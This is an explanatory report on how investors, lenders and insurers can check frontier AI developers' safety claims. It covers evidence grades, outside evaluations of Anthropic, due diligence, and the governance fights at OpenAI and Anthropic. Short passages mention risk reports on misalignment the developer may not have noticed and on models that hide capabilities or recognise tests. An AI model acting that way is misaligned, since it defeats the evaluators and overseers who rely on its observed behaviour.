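# What investors and insurers can verify about a frontier AI developer's safety practices

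## Safety claims, kinds of evidence and the providers of capital

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They make many safety claims, which are statements about their safeguards, tests and security, the risk that remains, and what they will do in future. A developer's investors, lenders and insurers can lose money if such a claim is false, and most of them cannot inspect the company to check.

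Definitions of "frontier" AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses computing power instead. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

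### What developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

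The law leaves the content of these disclosures largely to the developer. The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standards for them, and that its drafters dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee also noted that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage.

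A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic says its cards cover capabilities, known limitations, training, and the results of safety tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The company also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain its reasoning on whether it should continue developing and deploying its models given the risks.

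### Who provides the capital

Venture funds buy shares in private companies and can negotiate terms before they pay. Public shareholders buy at the market price on a stock exchange and have the same published documents as everyone else. Lenders want interest and repayment, and insurers cover specified losses in return for a premium.

Cloud companies are harder to classify. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival models. Suppliers can be lenders too. Notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's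 $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Five kinds of safety claim

The easiest claim to check is that a document or a body exists. Anthropic says it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect board members, and the company's governing documents can confirm this. The trust's existence doesn't establish how much power it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

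A claim that the company took some step is harder to verify, because the step is over and usually happened in private. Verifying it requires a record or a witness. For example, a developer may say that outsiders evaluated a model before release. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, the witness is METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR did assess the model, but it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a small number of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The assessment was much more limited than an investor might expect from the term "independent evaluation".

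A developer may also claim that a safeguard works to a stated degree. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses the degree in words. It argues that the company is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) that it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for pervasive misalignment it has not noticed. A numerical claim would be easier to test, though still not easy. For example, a developer might claim that a filter lets through fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000. If a tester sends *n* independent dangerous requests and the filter stops them all, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting the claim therefore takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and attackers look for different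 ones.

A claim that the remaining risk is low covers every safeguard at once, along with dangers that nobody has thought of. A year without a catastrophe is little evidence for the claim, because such a year is likely whether the annual risk is one in 10,000 or one in 100. The developer therefore has to argue from premises, and the checker has to judge the argument. Anthropic's August report lists ways its argument could fail, such as models having stronger hidden capabilities, or recognising tests more often, than the company believes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Risk Report, from February, and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. The risk may still have been low, since METR's finding was about the argument.

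A claim about future conduct cannot be verified when it is made. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it planned to embed outside evaluators from several organisations. In October it began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic had then acted on part of its promise, and a step already taken is much easier to verify than a plan. Other promises are conditional. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. A developer can also rewrite its framework, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

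### Six grades of evidence

Evidence for these claims runs from weak to strong: the company's word, a warranted statement, inspected records, outside tests of the product, tests with internal access, and continuous access.

A company's safety claims have some legal force in California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the committee's analysis, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For comparison, Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its share sale.

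A warranty is a statement of fact in a contract that gives the other side a remedy if it is false. Its wording may match a press release exactly, but the remedy gives the company a reason to check the statement before signing. The warranty still gives the investor no independent evidence, and the remedy has value only if the falsehood is discovered while the company can still pay.

Inspecting records lets an outsider see more than the company's summary, but only as far as the company allows. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a more limited METR review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but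 it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

In a product test, outsiders produce evidence themselves instead of receiving it. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access of an ordinary user. The version they test may also differ from the one in service next month. Product tests are better evidence than records for claims about how a model behaves. Records are better for claims about what the company did, since prompting a chatbot can't show whether a safety committee met.

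Internal access lets a tester read logs, switch off safeguards and rerun the company's own experiments, and it can change the tester's conclusions. METR saw a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other non-public data before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

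Continuous access matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. They rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. METR's employee-like access is a move toward those levels.

| Claim | Weakest evidence that can check it | What stays open |
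|---|---|---|
| A document or body exists | The document itself | Whether it affects decisions |
| The company took a step | Records or an outside witness | How well the company did it |
| A safeguard works to a stated degree | Outside tests, preferably with internal access | Attacks that nobody tried |
| The remaining risk is low | Internal access, which allows a judgement but no proof | Dangers missing from the argument |
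| The company will act in a stated way | None in advance; a contract can make a breach costly | Whether the company changes the promise |

These grades describe what the evaluator saw, and an investor usually sees less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could say that the redactions mattered and describe what was missing. A shareholder who reads the public version is therefore relying on METR's word, which is better than relying on Anthropic's but is not the same as internal access. Shareholders also cannot act as the independent evaluators themselves, because Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude anyone who holds equity in the company.

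### Hidden information and its consequences

Frontier developers have plenty of what economists call hidden information, meaning relevant facts that only one side of a deal knows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) published a curve showing how well the company's models predict text before their later training, and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Companies can have reasons for secrecy other than hiding a danger. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to keep useful information from competitors. But outsiders cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a danger.

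In 1970, George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how hidden information can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer an average price, owners of sound cars refuse to sell at it, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. This process, called adverse selection, can also apply to safety. Suppose investors would pay 10 extra for a careful developer, care costs 6, and half of the developers claiming to be careful are. Investors who cannot tell them apart pay 5 extra to each. A careful developer then spends 6 to earn 5, so it has a reason to stop. Brundage and colleagues make the same argument about frontier AI without the numbers. They say responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply.

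Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz applied the problem to insurance in 1976. An insurer that charges everyone the same average price overcharges careful customers, who leave, and is left with the risky ones. In their analysis, the insurer can instead offer a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Careful customers expect few losses and choose partial cover, so the insurer can identify them by their choice. Insurers have little loss history for frontier AI from which to price these options. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have excluded AI harms altogether. A proposed underwriting standard would use audits to distinguish careful customers from risky ones.

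Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears part of the loss. It arises here because investors and insurers can't fully see how a developer behaves after the deal. An insurer might inspect a model in March, when its filters are at their strictest, and price a one-year policy on that basis. In May the developer could loosen a filter because customers complain about refusals. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of small adjustment among the changes that can materially raise the potential for misuse. If the policy covers the resulting harm, the developer has less reason to resist the complaints.

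Michael Spence described in 1973, using education as the example, how an action can reveal hidden quality. It does so when its benefit is greater than the burden on a high-quality party but smaller than the burden on a low-quality one. Anthropic's decision to admit METR may qualify, since a developer with damaging secrets would have more to lose from such access. The access had a real downside for Anthropic, because METR published its finding about the warning threshold on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The right to redact reduces that downside, though, and investors learn very little from a signal that a careless developer would also find worth sending.

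### When a capital provider can oversee

Four conditions have to hold before an investor, lender or insurer can be said to oversee a developer's safety practices.

To check a safety claim, a provider of capital must be able to get the relevant information, and a large stake does not guarantee this. Anthropic's prospectus says its cloud arrangements give the cloud providers a view of its pricing and commercial terms, but these have no obvious bearing on whether a safeguard works.

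An investor or insurer must be able to understand the evidence it receives, or hire someone who can. Even METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A provider of capital must gain by acting on safety concerns. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. A safety delay would cost them fees and perhaps reduce the value of their shares, while much of the harm from an accident could fall on third parties. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes a similar gap in the prospectus, which contains little about risks to everyone else.

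Finally, it must be able to refuse or punish. Few of Anthropic's funders seem to be gatekeepers, meaning private parties whose approval a company needs. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote. By Mowshowitz's estimate, the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so one investor's refusal would hardly have hurt it. Funders can still set conditions. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

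A party that meets none of these conditions can still shape opinion. Nvidia, Microsoft and several other chip companies joined Google in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public sale, and an outsider might assume that such large buyers had checked the safety claims first. If a buyer could not see the evidence, interpret it, profit from acting on it or have any effect by walking away, its participation is only a signal. Under Spence's test, that signal is weak if a careless developer could have raised the same money.

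## What private investors can see and demand before they invest

An investor who buys shares directly from a private company can ask for its records before paying, and the checks that follow are called due diligence. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) explains that in venture capital, what these checks cover depends mainly on market custom and each fund's own policy. A fund can ask for all of a developer's safety tests or for none of them.

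### The steps of a funding round

In a funding round, investors first look at the team, the technology and the size of the market, relying largely on what the founders supply. The *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) from UT Ventures, a university venture fund, starts with three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the company can give a live demonstration using inputs the investor chooses, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and what its three biggest customers use the product for every day. The demonstration might expose a company that passes off human labour as AI, but none of the questions would expose a false safety claim.

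If both sides want to continue, they sign a term sheet, which outlines the price and main terms. The lead investor then sends a list of requests, and the company puts the documents in a data room, usually an online folder. The data room is a good way to check that a document or body exists. An investor can read a safety committee's charter and see who can overrule it. Dated records, such as the minutes of a release decision, can show that the company took a particular step. To judge whether a safeguard works, the investor can find only results that someone else produced. Aran and Packin's list of what investors examine in later rounds includes accounts, contracts, intellectual property and pay, but not safety tests.

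Investors can ask management why the developer believes the remaining risk is low and which assumption it trusts least. The answers may reveal careless reasoning, but they are still the company's own account. Former employees may be better sources on whether a test took place. Aran and Packin cite a survey of nearly 900 venture investors, who for each deal made an average of ten reference calls, spent 118 hours, and took 83 days to close.

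Investors often hire outside professionals to carry out checks after the term sheet. A technical adviser could test a safeguard directly if the developer allowed it. Devising realistic attacks is slow, even though a script can send a few thousand requests quickly. An adviser with ten business days, as METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1, could perhaps judge one filter, but would have to accept much of the argument that the overall risk is low without checking it.

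An investor can also ask the developer to warrant facts about the past in the purchase contract, for example that it ran every test its safety framework required before its latest release. In US venture deals the company normally lists any exceptions in a separate schedule, so asking for this warranty may reveal a skipped test before the investor pays. A warranty that the remaining risk is low would be much less useful, because a court would struggle to establish that it was false. Damages usually compensate for financial loss, so an investor whose shares have tripled may have nothing to claim for, even if the tests never happened.

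Information rights are contract terms that entitle an investor to see specified company records, and they continue after closing. They typically cover financial statements and budgets, and smaller investors often don't get them. An investor who wants incident logs or evaluators' reports has to negotiate for them. With those records, the investor could check whether the developer keeps its promises, such as a promise to admit outside evaluators. But venture investors don't generally see what they do after investing as their most important work. In the survey that Aran and Packin cite, 49% ranked choosing companies as the main source of value, and 27% ranked their work after investing.

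A director sees board papers, questions executives and votes, but usually has to keep board matters confidential. A board observer attends meetings but can't vote, and the company can often exclude observers from sensitive discussions. A director or observer could learn whether the board considered a risk report before a release. A large stake doesn't guarantee either position. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 without a board seat or observer rights, according to court disclosures described in Allocations' *Anthropic S-1*. Microsoft had neither a seat nor observer rights at OpenAI when the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023.

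### What investors ask about responsible AI

Several organisations have written guides for investors who want to ask about AI risks. Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of technology founders and investors, planned a protocol for AI startups and their funders. Its *Overview* describes the protocol as a decision guide and accountability mechanism. The World Economic Forum (2024) published a playbook with the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments, arguing that investors should use the influence their capital gives them. Radical Ventures, a venture fund, released a framework based on its own diligence and invited other investors to share redacted cases. These would be valuable because outsiders rarely see what a company told its investors.

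Reframe Venture, a network of venture investors, released a due diligence tool in late 2025. Its *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) tells investors to use the tool to choose their questions and not to send it to founders as a form. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) says the questions cover governance, data and dependence on suppliers. Dependence on a model supplier is mostly a concern for a frontier developer's customers. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, has a questionnaire for pension funds and other investors to put to the venture firms that manage their money. Pandian and Dunbar, who work for PRI, suspected that most such checks on venture funds were "light touch".

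*The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), by the Australian fund manager Alphinity and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, includes a complete questionnaire. It is mainly for investors in listed companies of all kinds and awards one point for each of ten indicators.

| Indicator | What earns the point | What an investor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | The board or a committee has responsibility for AI and receives a report at least yearly | A charter for the duty; a "yes" for the reports |
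| Board capability | At least one director has strong technology experience | Evidence: biographies |
| Public policy | The company publishes a responsible-AI policy | Evidence: the policy |
| Sensitive uses | The policy requires extra approval for high-risk uses | The policy for the rule; a "yes" for compliance |
| Targets | The policy has clear targets, such as the share of staff trained | Evidence: the written targets |
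| Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI, possibly alongside other work | A "yes" |
| Employee awareness | The company runs an awareness programme | A "yes" |
| System integration | Risk management, product development and purchasing all apply the policy | A "yes" |
| Incidents | The company tracks AI incidents and reports them internally | A "yes" |
| Metrics | The company publishes measures linked to the policy | Evidence: the figures |

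The last four "yes" answers concern what the company does from day to day, which is where an outsider most needs evidence. Alphinity and CSIRO recommend completing the list through a brief conversation with investor relations staff or similar. Their own research suggests that this puts too much trust in the company's answers. Of the 28 companies they interviewed, 40% had an internal policy and 10% had published one. The researchers repeatedly found policies with little sign of implementation.

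A frontier developer with a published safety framework and technologists on its board would probably score well even if its safeguards failed. For riskier companies, Alphinity and CSIRO offer a more detailed set of 42 questions. One is whether independent experts evaluate the company's models, and a suggested metric is the rate of such evaluations. This is closer to what an investor in a frontier developer needs to know, but the rate doesn't show how much access the experts had.

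Surveys suggest that many investors don't ask about responsible AI at all. Reframe Venture and its partners surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, and fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence (UK Private Capital, 2026). *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house.

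The share among all venture investors is probably lower, because the organisers distributed the survey through responsible and impact investing networks. "Responsible AI" also covers privacy and bias, and these summaries do not include a figure for how many investors asked a frontier developer about catastrophic risk.

### Pressure on diligence in the largest rounds

*Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Anthropic gave prospective investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers. The company was reportedly seeking up to $50 billion, and one market insider counted $200 billion of demand from ten money managers. The deadline applied to offers, so some investors may have done their checks earlier or continued them afterwards. Garfinkle doesn't report what safety records, if any, Anthropic showed them.

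Safety was also missing from a prominent outside analysis of the company that June. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, identified five gaps in what investors needed to know to justify a $965 billion valuation: gross margin, the make-up of revenue, profitability, governance and the cost of computing power. The governance questions were about who would control the company. In a later interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes did advise investors to look in the prospectus for safety incidents, testing and monitoring.

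When investors compete for shares, it can be rational not to ask about safety. Suppose an investment will gain 50 if the developer's safety claims are true and lose 100 if they are false, and there is a 2% chance that they are false. Without checks, the investor's expected gain is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. Perfect checks would let the investor avoid the loss, raising the expected gain to 0.98 × 50 = 49. But if asking questions creates more than about a 4% chance of losing the shares to someone else, the investor does better not to ask. This calculation leaves out any harm to third parties.

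Aran and Packin describe the same pressure in venture capital generally. About 6% of investments produce at least 60% of returns, so missing a great company can cost a fund more than backing a bad one. During the boom of the early 2020s, investors made fewer reference calls and skipped background checks. Many relied on "proxy due diligence", treating the presence of well-known investors as evidence that somebody had checked the company.

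Investors' checks can fail badly, as they did with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised over $2 billion before it collapsed in 2022. Sequoia Capital invested $214 million after what it called a rigorous process, and Tiger Global hired the consultancy Bain before investing $38 million. Yet Sequoia missed the problematic ties between FTX and its founder's trading firm. Aran and Packin argue that FTX's investors concentrated on technology and market potential and neglected fraud and governance. Having well-known investors is similarly weak evidence for an AI developer's safety claims unless those investors say what they checked.

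Some investors buy in through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools money to buy shares in one company. Mascarenhas reports in *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Thrive Capital led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares, it also set up an SPV for its own fund investors. An SPV's members depend on the manager's diligence because the SPV, not its members, deals with the company.

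A buyer who invests through layered SPVs may not know who holds the underlying shares. Garfinkle's market insider had seen several SPVs with more than four layers. Anthropic (2026) warned that its transfer rules void any sale of its shares to an SPV, and that unapproved buyers have no stockholder rights. Garfinkle nevertheless describes it as common knowledge that SPVs are among Anthropic's shareholders. A buyer at the end of such a chain has to confirm that the shares exist before looking into safety tests.

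A contract can give holders of non-voting shares access to records, but they cannot vote to act on what they find. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders and the trust hold power at Anthropic, whichever investors buy the most stock. This may protect safety decisions from impatient investors, but it also limits what a cautious investor could do if the founders and trustees were wrong.

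Cloud companies ought to be the best informed investors, since they employ AI researchers who can interpret technical evidence. But as the developer's suppliers, they also profit when it grows. Rolfes told Morningstar that they were "essentially financing their customer". Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That is at least four times the new investment, even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion.

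Diligence is harder still when investors compete with the developer, as Amazon and Google do. Test results and training details that would help them judge a safety claim might also help them build competing models, so the developer has a legitimate reason to withhold evidence from some of the investors best able to understand it. An independent evaluator could examine the evidence and share only its conclusions.

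### Conditions on the money

An investor can keep some influence after closing by committing a total amount, paying part of it and releasing the rest when the developer meets a condition. For example, the second payment could depend on an outside evaluator confirming by a set date that a safeguard had passed an agreed test. If the developer missed that date, it would not receive the payment. The parties would still have to agree on the evaluator's access and on what happens if the developer replaces the model before the test.

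The publicly known funding conditions concern matters other than safety. Amazon tied a further $20 billion to commercial milestones, and Google can similarly tie funding to revenue targets. SoftBank's 2025 condition for OpenAI concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Most funding contracts are confidential, so some may contain unreported safety conditions. Revenue targets can work against safety, because a developer that delays a release to repair a safeguard loses sales and may then miss out on a funding payment.

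To secure a safety condition, an investor would also have to be willing to withhold the money. When investors offer several times what the developer is trying to raise, the developer can sell shares to a less demanding investor.

A supplier of computing power may be able to make a more credible threat. In June, Rolfes reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side could end with 90 days' notice. He estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. But SpaceX also owns the rival developer xAI, so Anthropic would have reason to suspect that any request from SpaceX for safety records was an attempt to learn its secrets.

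## What investors did in the disputes over control of OpenAI and Anthropic

Disputes over who controls OpenAI and Anthropic have made some investors' terms public. They also show how investors use their power when they think their money is at risk.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive, November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors held stakes in a subsidiary that capped their profits. OpenAI told them in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone. They had no duty to maximise returns. Neither Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, nor venture investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures had a vote on the board.

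On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The only public reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft's executives learned of it minutes before the announcement, and the venture investors seem to have had no warning.

Within a day, investors were pressing the board to bring Altman back. They couldn't outvote the directors, but some took legal advice about suing the board. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and employees now had reason to fear the sale would collapse. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman there, and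 wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

The job offer probably mattered more than the threats about money. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied its computing power, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people, leaving the directors in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

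OpenAI's board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and investors pressed it to back down without waiting to learn why it had removed Altman. Some people concerned about AI risk concluded that investors had overridden a safety body. That is partly right, but the directors hadn't given anyone evidence to assess, and they published no incident report, test result or internal document. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive they appointed, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI said the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That summary is fairly weak evidence, because the new board commissioned the investigation and never published the full report.

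Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, who also left the board and had been OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors therefore had information about whether the company's safety claims were trustworthy, but they kept it from the investors and staff whose support they needed.

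Investors helped reverse the decision of OpenAI's board, which was responsible for the company's mission, to remove Sam Altman. They had no safety evidence to weigh at the time. Such evidence probably would not have changed their minds, because they and the staff stood to lose a great deal of money if Altman did not return.

### Funding conditions and the attorneys general, 2024 to 2025

After the crisis, investors put conditions about OpenAI's structure into their contracts. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company and remove the cap on profits within two years. OpenAI reportedly asked the same investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic.

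SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a shorter deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion. The round would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Like the 2024 terms, this condition was about what investors would own, and no known term in either round required OpenAI to show that a safeguard worked.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have satisfied investors but ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would instead have received shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both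 offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Safety evidence played some part in the attorneys general's decisions on OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2025 Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths that followed long conversations with its chatbot, and concluded that the safeguards had not worked. Their evidence was harm that had already happened and been reported in the news. On 28 October both offices said they would not oppose the restructuring, subject to conditions.

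| Party | What it could withhold | What it wanted | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in the 2024 round | Up to $6.6 billion, by asking for it back | Ordinary shares without a profit cap | Both |
| SoftBank | $20 billion of the planned round | A restructuring by the end of 2025 | The restructuring, two months early |
| Microsoft | Its consent to the new structure | A defined stake and lasting access to the technology | About 27% of the company, and rights to its models and products until 2032 |
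| Attorneys general | Their agreement not to oppose the plan | Nonprofit control and protection for safety decisions | A nonprofit that appoints and removes the company's directors, and a safety committee that can stop a release |

The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair does not sit on the company's board but may observe the board's meetings. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

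These are the only publicly known safety terms that anyone obtained in the restructuring. The attorneys general had far less technical expertise than Microsoft, but they had a duty to the public. OpenAI also couldn't take its request to a different attorney general, though it could try to replace an investor. Their terms still leave much unverified, because the committee relies largely on the company for information and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

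SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025, even though the nonprofit had kept control. Investors could evidently accept a powerful nonprofit once they had ordinary shares. They may therefore have lost less from the attorneys general's demands than the earlier plan suggested.

Microsoft secured one independent check in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of outside experts must verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended on when that happened. A large investor can evidently negotiate outside verification of a technical claim when its revenue depends on it.

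The settlement may not be permanent. Fried, a legal scholar who has compared the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. Future investors could then weaken the safety terms by offering a lower price, even without mentioning safety.

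### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a donor who held no shares in OpenAI, tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

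On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its mission by becoming the company's main investor failed for the same reason, according to SFist (2026). Musk's lawyer said he was preparing an appeal.

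The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. It also shows that anyone who funds a developer because of a promise can lose the right to sue by waiting for conclusive evidence of a breach. The time limit for suing can start once the funder has good reason to suspect a breach, while the proof may be in records that only the company holds.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

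Anthropic tried to decide in advance who would protect its mission. When it closed its third major funding round in 2023, it changed its charter to create a special class of stock, Class T, for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees who elect their own successors.

The Trust acts mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its share of the board grew in stages and that since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees advise management, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily operations. If the trustees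 thought a release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace those they had elected.

Critics doubt that this amounts to much power, partly because stockholders can change the Trust's terms without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. The required majority rises over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), but Anthropic did not publish the figure. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier charter under which holders of 85% of the general voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock, could approve a change. It is unclear whether this was the override Anthropic had described. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no way in the September 2026 charter for stockholders to overrule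 the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished in October.

Secrecy was also a problem for prospective shareholders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic's executives had presented the company to stock-market investors while the Trust's terms were still undisclosed.

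A second criticism is about how the Trust has used its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. His departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive can break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The Trust had the right to elect a majority, but for at least four months its directors could not outvote the others.

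The trustees' independence from management is also open to question. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who can later take an executive post may have a financial interest in staying on good terms with management. In October the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire technical advisers, but they would need to know which questions to ask.

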